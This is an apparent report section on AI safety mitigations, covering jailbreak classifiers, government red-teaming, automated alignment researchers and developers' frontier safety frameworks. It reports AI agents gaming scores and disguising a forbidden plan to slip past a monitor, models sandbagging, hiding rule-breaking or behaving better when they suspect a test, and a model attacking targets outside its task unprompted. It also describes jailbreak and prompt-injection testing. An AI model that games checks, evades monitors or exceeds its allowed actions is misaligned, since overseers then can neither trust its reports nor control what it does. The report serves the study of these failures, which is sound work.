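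According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other teams later found that TAR struggled to resist retraining and made the model write badly. One of those teams included several people whom Tamirisa and colleagues had thanked for their advice. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, but they included a combination of methods that works in a similar way.

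This record is discouraging for anyone who hoped to protect open models easily, but it also shows a strength of outside research. The inventors released their code and models, so critics could test the claim themselves. Only a few testers can test a developer's classifiers this way, and they need the developer's consent.

### Training models not to act covertly

Alignment research on frontier models is much harder to do alone. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a joint study of whether training could stop OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models from acting covertly, for example by hiding that they had broken a rule or by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). They used deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written principles, in this case against deception, before it acts.

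The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion itself made the models behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes its actions are real. A few serious failures remained even in the tests.

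Apollo Research and OpenAI would each have found it hard to do this study alone. Apollo had experience designing situations that tempt a model to deceive, but it couldn't retrain o3. OpenAI could have done the training without Apollo, and perhaps built the tests too, but readers would have had only the word of the company selling the model for a thirtyfold improvement. OpenAI still had a say in everything, since the study needed its models, its training method and its agreement to publish.

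### Government testers and developers' safeguards

In UK AISI's work with OpenAI, by contrast, the developer built safeguards against biological misuse and the institute tried to break them. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and the August release of GPT-5. UK AISI had access to unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. The institute reported what it found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again.

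OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct its policy enforcement or retrain its classifiers. The most useful tests covered the whole product rather than one part at a time, and revealed mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its monitoring. Anthropic had found a similar problem when an installation fault spoiled its first classifier test. Researchers who study a safeguard on its own, as most academics have to, would miss such faults.

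UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they found one. OpenAI had turned off bans for the institute's testers, so some of the weaknesses they found would have been much harder for a criminal to discover.

CAISI, the American institute, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This speed is an advantage of leaving the repair to the developer, because only OpenAI could have changed the product.

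The two institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers before and after it released models that used them. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), one of their findings led the company to redesign the safeguard, because a simple patch would have left similar weaknesses open. Four months later, Cunningham and colleagues presented the design that reads prompts and answers together, and thanked both institutes and FAR.AI for testing versions of it. Anthropic hasn't said that this was the redesign, but the timing makes it likely. If so, outsiders contributed a good deal to the most successful developer-led mitigation among these cases.

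The companies wrote these accounts, which is a weakness. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, and UK AISI both refer readers to the companies' posts for the details. A company is unlikely to describe a report that it ignored, and the institutes depend on the companies for access.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT Agent's training prevented bad answers to 88% of the dangerous prompts in one set and 97% in another, and that its monitor caught 84% of those in a third. But the blogger ailabwatch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, points out that once OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses its testers found, it was no longer clear how hard it would be to find new ones. A second team could settle this by testing the repaired system from scratch. UK AISI's repeated rounds of testing come fairly close, although its testers already knew the system and had OpenAI's help.

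Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's nuclear arsenal, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The classifier already runs on Claude's traffic, and early data suggest that it works well, according to Anthropic. The company planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build their own. Anthropic says the government contributed expertise in the subject and industry contributed technical skill. That seems fair. Much of what a nuclear classifier must recognize is secret, so neither a developer nor a university could easily have supplied it, and the officials who know it don't train language models.

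### Who built what

| Mitigation | Who did the work | What it needed | Best result | Main weakness | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Anthropic, with paid attackers | a helpful-only model; Claude's traffic | blocked over 95% of automated attacks | later testers found four universal jailbreaks | on Claude models |
| Probe and classifier (2026) | Anthropic, with outside testers | Claude's activations and traffic | one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, at 3.5% of the older cost | too few weaknesses found for a firm comparison | trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
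| *Deep Ignorance* filter | EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford | open data; enough chips to train small models | withstood 10,000 steps of retraining | models can use information supplied to them | developers filter data but give no details |
| TAR | universities and the Center for AI Safety | an open-weight model; public supercomputers | 35% on biology questions after attack, against 70.5% unprotected | large loss of general ability; did poorly in later tests | left out of a later comparison |
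| Training against covert behavior | Apollo Research and OpenAI | the weights of o3 and o4-mini; tests for deception | covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% | models may have suspected a test | extends a method OpenAI already used |
| Tests of biological safeguards | UK AISI and OpenAI | prototypes and internal information | more than a dozen reports, followed by repairs | nobody has measured what remains | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 |
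| Nuclear classifier | Anthropic and the NNSA | secret knowledge of nuclear weapons | "works well" in early use | few published figures | on Claude's traffic |

Differences in control of the model explain this division of labour better than differences in skill. Developers built the safeguards that have to sit inside or around a closed model, while outsiders worked on models they could download or train themselves. Ideas moved between the groups quite easily. Anthropic's probe started as an academic technique, and Anthropic, OpenAI's biological safeguards and *Deep Ignorance* all save money by using a cheap check to select what goes to an expensive one.

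*Deep Ignorance* is the case that resources explain least. Any large developer could have paid for the experiment many times over and had better data for it. The outsiders led because they were willing to publish the details, and perhaps because companies that don't release their weights have less reason to worry about others retraining their models. That second reason doesn't apply to Meta or OpenAI, which have both released open-weight models.

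Outsiders contributed most consistently by attacking safeguards that others had built. They did so in both of Anthropic's classifier projects and in OpenAI's biological testing, and TAR's critics did so uninvited. This is a strong argument for giving outsiders access but a weaker one for letting them set the research agenda, because testers mostly respond to what developers have chosen to build.

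The developers' mitigations also reached users much sooner. Anthropic could install its own classifiers, while EleutherAI has to rely on developers to adopt the method in its paper. Even if an outsider's method works, the outsider may never find out whether anyone uses it.

Seven cases can't settle who should lead, especially as they aren't a random sample. They include only projects that somebody finished and chose to describe. If Anthropic tried and dropped five other safeguards in 2025, or a university group spent a year on a method that failed, the table would look the same. Developers probably hide more failures than academics do, since they have products to protect. Anthropic described the serious weaknesses in its older classifiers in the same paper that announced a better design, and it might have kept quiet without one. But journals and conferences also prefer successes, so the outsiders'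 record probably looks better than it should too.

Secrecy makes the developers' part of the table harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method to protect the system, which is reasonable but prevents others from replicating the work exactly. OpenAI may have a better data filter than EleutherAI's, in which case developers lead in that area too, and outsiders lead only in published work. The mitigations also can't be ranked by their results, because a block rate for jailbreaks, a score on biology questions and a rate of covert actions have no common scale, and none of them measures how likely a mitigation is to prevent an actual attack.

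## AI systems that carry out safety research

Human researchers designed all of these mitigations, but developers have begun giving some of this work to AI agents. By the narrow count, outside actors employ more than five times as many safety researchers as developers do. If agents did most of the research, their larger numbers of researchers would matter much less than computing power and early access to the strongest models, and developers have more of both.

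People disagree about how soon this could happen. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could take over all AI research and development by 2028, according to IFP, an American think tank. Two studies from the summer of 2026 give a better idea of what agents can already do as researchers. Both relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 but had very different results.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

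In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train small open-weight models to correct ten alignment failures. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate because the agents worked only on failures that researchers already know how to measure.

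| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model the agents trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | agrees with a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
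| Deception | says under pressure what it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
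| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results but could not use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

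Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for the agents to improve on. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

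Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate week-long experiment, agents reduced all ten failures together in a 72-billion-parameter model.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The human baseline was weak on three of the seven, where no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability.

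Chen and colleagues don't treat the agents' and people's results as directly comparable, because the agents could learn from their scores and try again, while the people submitted their ideas without testing them. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Researchers at frontier developers might have done better, since they have more time and resources.

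Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it was. It compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for people, but the 20% is the average of the human ideas. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human method.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic pays. The $960 excludes the cost of chips, but 150 attempts at 30 minutes each need only about 75 hours of training on one chip.

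Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But all the agents had first read a survey of published research, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods used one published technique. In a single test run without the survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. So the agents still needed human ideas, even if they didn't need a human supervisor to choose among them.

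### Questions without a score

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and chips for its experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

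Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty servers and running hundreds of experiments. They had also reviewed the literature, and their first hypotheses were judged reasonable. But they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

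AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither looked for a better approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. The agents had days for questions that had taken the authors months, though their unspent budgets suggest that more time would not have helped much. Later models may do better, and the team plans to test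 some of them.

Since Opus 4.8 did the work in both studies, the contrast probably comes mostly from the tasks. Tasks can be hard to classify, however. In an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. IFP calls this open-ended research and reports that the agents beat two human researchers by 97% to 23%. Kirgis and colleagues class it with the narrow tasks, because the agents could measure their progress automatically. Their classification seems more useful here, since the agents in their own study were also free to choose their methods and failed without an automatic measure of progress.

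If this is right, automation will help some mitigations much sooner than others. Researchers can already count how many jailbreaks a classifier stops and how many harmless questions it blocks, so agents can try to improve both numbers. But nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model would behave well in untested situations.

### Resolution's bet on theory

Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026, hopes to automate research on that harder kind of question. Its founders come from Timaeus, a research nonprofit, and from the team at UK AISI that ran the Alignment Project, a public grant programme. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, leads the research. Resolution wants to reach 40 to 80 staff within two years, which would make it about as large as Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's safety team by the narrow count.

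Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The money will pay for AI models and for small and medium-sized experiments, but Resolution plans no large training runs. If an AI agent costs $4 an hour, a tenth of the unconditional money would buy 2.7 million hours of agent time, or roughly 1,350 working years. Few outside groups have ever had that much research labour, even if an agent's hour is often worth less than a person's.

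The founders argue mainly that theory makes it easier to tell good automated research from bad. Agents can produce far more results than people can check. Unlike an experiment, which shows what happened in one setting, a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Using both gives researchers two different ways to screen out mistakes.

A made-up example shows when this works. Suppose agents produce 100 promising results, of which 10 are right, and experiments let through all the right ones and a fifth of the wrong ones. That leaves 10 right and 18 wrong, so 36% of the remaining results are right. A theoretical check that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes would leave only three or four wrong results, raising that share to about 74%. But if the theory and the experiments share a false assumption, the second check removes none of the wrong results.

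*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for worrying about AI systems that carry out safety research. Two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote it while at UK AISI. The paper argues that even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but false assessment of a model's safety. Ten papers might each suggest that a model is safe while all relying on the same mistaken idea about how models work. Anyone who counted them as independent evidence would be far too confident.

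Theory can expose an error in a chain of reasoning but can't show that the assumptions fit a real model. The guarantees Resolution hopes to prove would hold once training is long enough and uses enough data, but it isn't clear how anyone would know that a particular model had reached that point. Comparable guarantees exist for some simpler learning methods but not for neural networks. Agents also need judgement to choose which theorem to prove, and the two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed because of poor judgement.

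Resolution concedes most of this. It calls its theories "toy", says that even a formal proof would still need experiments to support it, and isn't confident that automation will work in time. Its argument is therefore a better case for using theory alongside experiments than for expecting theory to make automation reliable. The founders also think that developers' safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. If they are right, the grant is reasonable even if the work is unlikely to succeed, because it funds research that developers probably wouldn't do.

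### Whether outsiders can buy the same research

Cheap agents should help outsiders with problems they can study on open-weight models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that corrects safety failures. Anthropic has published the code for that agent and for its later automated researchers. A university group with one good chip and a few thousand dollars could run a similar search for better refusal training. It would no longer have to match a company's salaries to get the experiments done.

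However, the group can rent only the models that developers choose to offer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of companies and other organizations that defend computer systems. The public didn't get a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, until June. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. That may be a sensible safeguard, but it also affects outsiders who want an agent's help with research on biological safeguards. Customers later lost all access to Fable 5 for a time.

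Anthropic also silently gave a weaker model to some Fable 5 users who were building their own AI systems, Fortune (2026) reported. It promised more openness after researchers complained. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI's self-improvement, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The restriction also kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing Anthropic's strongest model, because it limited the model's ability to do AI research.

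Even an outsider with an equally good agent may lack a comparable model for it to work on. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, which had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same kind of score that the researchers reported, so the result may overstate how well the trained checkpoint would behave elsewhere. Outsiders could rent Opus 4.8, which is more capable than Sonnet 5, but they couldn't repeat the experiment without the checkpoint.

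Automation will therefore probably narrow developers' lead in research on safeguards for open models and widen it in research on aligning their own models. The second effect seems more important if the worst failures appear only in the newest models. IFP warns that automated research could also increase the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can buy. A large budget doesn't solve this problem. Resolution thinks developers may refuse to share their strongest models with outsiders who lack good security, and gives this as one reason for building a large organization.

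A developer's safety team may not benefit from the lead either, because it will have to compete with research on more capable models for use of the agents, as it already does for chips.

### A developer's model as judge

In Anthropic's study, Opus 4.8 proposed the training methods, approved the code before it ran and looked for cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Some other agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as their best.

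The 2.4% includes only the cheating that Opus 4.8 recognized. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents with the same weights and training are likely to make related mistakes, so a monitor could miss the errors of an agent built on the same model. People may miss them too. Training rewards models for work that human judges approve, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people don't notice. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

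Kirgis and colleagues' study provides some evidence that AI reviewers can criticize AI research usefully. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, although it usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one. A developer that wants to release a model needs a reviewer that can tell good research from bad.

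Resolution plans to have models check their work against models from other families. That should catch some errors a model would miss in its own work, though different developers' models are trained on much of the same text and may miss some of the same errors. Outsiders can also rerun Anthropic's experiments on the small open-weight models with a monitor they choose. They can't rerun the experiments on the early version of Opus 4.8, so they have to take Anthropic's word for the result that matters most to its products.

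## Which mitigations are enough at a given capability level, and who decides

Outsiders also have to take a developer's word when it declares a model safe enough to sell. The large developers decide this by similar procedures, which they wrote themselves, and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has passed.

### From test to decision

A developer first measures what a model can do without mitigations, usually on a helpful-only version, and compares the result with a capability threshold. If the model is below the threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If it is above, the developer applies the mitigations that its frontier safety framework requires and tests the model again while people try to get past those mitigations. The developer then estimates the residual risk and decides whether to release the model, restrict who can use it, improve the mitigations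 or hold it back. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the acceptable level of risk depends partly on how the developer will release the model.

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before answering. Anthropic (2026) says the tests probably didn't miss much.

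It can also be unclear whether a result crosses the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the decision relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work.

The second test depends on who attacks. According to the Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have. If those testers fail, an attacker with less access will probably fail too, unless they are more skilled or have more time.

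### Why both tests are necessary

Some developers have published only one of the two tests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from FAR.AI, explains what each would miss alone. A model may give no dangerous answers because it lacks dangerous knowledge. Its weak safeguards then become a problem only when the developer reuses them on a successor that has more of that knowledge. Another model may have a great deal of dangerous knowledge but reliably refuse to share it. The second test's result then looks reassuring, but it doesn't show how much harm someone could do with stolen weights.

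The researchers tested the idea on four models. They measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
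| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on the first test, and o1 looks about as safe as Gemini on the second. Only the two tests together show that GPT-4o has the knowledge to help and does so, and that o1's weights need careful protection.

Bowen and colleagues set the danger thresholds at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and call both numbers arbitrary. They had no access to models without mitigations, so they used questions harmless enough that the models would not refuse them. Their chemistry questions came from the same family of tests as the biology set on which O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% by always picking the longest answer. If that strategy also works on the chemistry set, Gemini's 45% may reflect very little knowledge of chemistry.

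Developers' reporting was uneven at the time. OpenAI published results both with and without mitigations for o1. Anthropic published only what its Claude 3 and 3.5 models could do with few refusals, Google published only results with mitigations for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek published neither for R1.

### How much a safeguard has to stop

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two tests combine into an estimate of residual risk:

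expected successes = attempts × share that gets past the safeguard × chance that each of those succeeds

Suppose people make 1,000 malicious attempts a year, the safeguard stops 99% of them, and each of the remaining ten has a 1% chance of ending in a successful attack. The expected number of successes is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

| Case | Attempts stopped | Chance that each remaining attempt succeeds | Expected successes a year |
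|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 99% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Stronger model, same safeguard | 99% | 10% | 1 |
| Stronger model, better safeguard | 99.9% | 10% | 0.1 |

If a stronger model makes each attempt that gets past a safeguard ten times as likely to succeed, the safeguard has to let through a tenth as many to keep the risk steady. A safeguard that stopped 99% of attacks would then have to stop 99.9%, which is hard to achieve and hard to prove. Testers need about 300 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that a safeguard stops at least 99%, and about 3,000 for 99.9%.

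The calculation also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. A jailbreak that works on everything and spreads online would break this assumption. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone publishes one, and that it then works all year. With the stronger model, 1,000 unstopped attempts would produce 100 successes, so a 5% chance of such a jailbreak adds five expected successes a year. Improving the safeguard from 99% to 99.9% would lower the total only from about 6 to 5.1. Closing the jailbreak within a week would lower it further, to about 0.2, if attempts are spread evenly over the year.

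Other assumptions could fail too. A more capable model may attract more attackers. The people who get past a safeguard are probably more skilled than those it stops, so their chance of success may be well above average. A more capable model may also help with a worse weapon, in which case the same number of successes would do more harm.

The Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun building models of this kind. They combine test results with experts' estimates of how many attackers there are and how long each would keep trying, then vary the inputs to see which matter most. The experts' estimates are probably the weakest part, because biological attacks are too rare to provide much data.

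### Two levels for biological weapons

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could help more capable groups make novel weapons, which might be far more destructive. For CB-1 models, Anthropic uses classifiers, monitoring and access limits, and protects the weights against theft.

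A safeguard that is enough at CB-1 may be inadequate at CB-2 because the attackers differ. Cunningham and colleagues' testers needed 27 hours on average to find each universal jailbreak. That much work would deter many novices, but it would matter little to a funded team with months available.

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its prize programme combined, because it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than those outsiders can imitate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal in October, nearly three months early, with an automated system it had built. Anthropic judged the result itself, by comparing the system's findings with those from prize programmes run between April and September.

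Anthropic also sets the thresholds. On May 26, 2026, it revised the one for novel weapons, CB-2, "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the revised threshold, although it said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The new wording may well be more accurate. Anthropic published the changes, so outsiders can compare the two versions, but they would need its full test results to tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

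A similar change was made a year earlier to the rules on theft. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Both changes may have been reasonable, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company's claim to have met a standard when the company can change that standard shortly beforehand.

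### Two levels for cyberattacks

OpenAI's levels for cyberattacks depend more on how much the model can do by itself. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model counts as High if, for example, it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

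OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time in February 2026, when it took that precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex. On September 1, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. It began releasing the model to selected organizations two days later and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

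OpenAI therefore treated the Critical level as a reason to restrict the release, not to prevent it. This is better justified for hacking than it would be for novel biological weapons. Defenders use the same skills as attackers to find a system's flaws before criminals do, so withholding the model from everyone would harm defenders too. But the safety of the arrangement depends on how well the public version refuses harmful requests and on whom OpenAI chooses as testers.

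Restricting who may request an attack also does little to stop a model that attacks unprompted. In late September, The Next Web reported on UK AISI's tests of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs in a simulated network, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The tests show what Astra might do if the classifiers failed, but not how often the classifiers would have stopped it.

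The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was allowed to do. A developer that judges its own models can evidently decide to hold one back even when that is expensive, although OpenAI made this decision a few months after its agents had broken into another company.

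### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, linked each capability level to mitigations. GovAI, a research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. GovAI credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

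Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The new policy separates the mitigations Anthropic plans to apply itself from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also commits to publishing a roadmap of its safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks, with some outside review.

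Anthropic gave the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation as reasons. It had hoped other companies would copy its policy and governments would turn such policies into law, but this had only partly happened. It also argued that stopping while others continued would not make the world safer. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, criminals can use that one, so holding back a second model may prevent few attacks.

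Every developer can cite another's release by the same reasoning, so two companies that would each have stopped alone may both carry on. The company that wants to proceed also decides whether its rival's model is comparable. A second dangerous model adds risk even if an equally capable one already exists, because the second may have different weaknesses and its developer may lose control of it.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for admitting openly that it wouldn't keep its promise. But people had relied on the promise, he argues, and breaking it makes developers and governments less likely to trust one another's commitments in future. In a second post, thezvi describes the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time.

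One argument for a plan instead of rules is that a developer that follows an outdated rule to the letter may work on the wrong mitigation. Anthropic wrote its early rules before it knew how to measure what they required. In 2023, for example, it promised that its tests would include a margin to cover models trained with up to six times as much computing power, and a year later it found that its methods couldn't predict that margin with confidence. But Anthropic could have replaced individual rules without giving up its promise to stop when its mitigations were inadequate.

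Later versions restored some checks. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. By July Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has separate rules on choosing reviewers and on their access.

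NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders can together dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could use this power in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests.

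When its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic made a new promise that sounds much like its old one. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, but Anthropic still decides how long that is.

### Safety cases

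OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers be required to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This would move the decision earlier. Developers' current procedure mainly covers release, but an agent can break into another company's servers while its developer is still testing it. A safety case made during training would have to rely on checkpoints and experience with earlier models, because the finished model would not yet exist.

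Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. Anthropic makes eight main claims about the danger that a model might pursue its own goals. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior in every context is "very unlikely". A critic can dispute one claim without disputing the whole report.

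Anthropic supports the second of these claims with four pieces of evidence. Two suggest that such misalignment is unlikely, and the other two that it is only somewhat unlikely. Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. But if all four assume that tests would expose a misaligned model, the conclusion is too strong. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this mistake in automated safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

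A safety case makes the reasoning easier to check, but someone still has to accept or reject it. If developers approve their own safety cases, a law requiring them would mainly produce better records of the developers' opinions.

### What experts recommend

Uuk and colleagues' survey gives some idea of which measures experts would choose. The ranges below show how many experts agreed that each measure would effectively reduce risk, from the lowest to the highest figure across four risk areas: critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and other threats to public safety, and discrimination.

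| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the developer's testing | 63–83% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

At least 91% of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. When asked for the best combination of ten, almost two-thirds included outside audits. Some experts warned that a developer's conflict of interest may bias its own risk assessment towards release. Others doubted that auditors had standard methods, or that audits could detect slow and complex harms.

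The survey is better evidence of what safety researchers believe than of what works. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited took part, and those from industry were less likely to respond than the rest. The survey also didn't cover how strong a filter or an audit should be at each level of capability, so it doesn't show which combination would be enough for a model at CB-2 or Critical.

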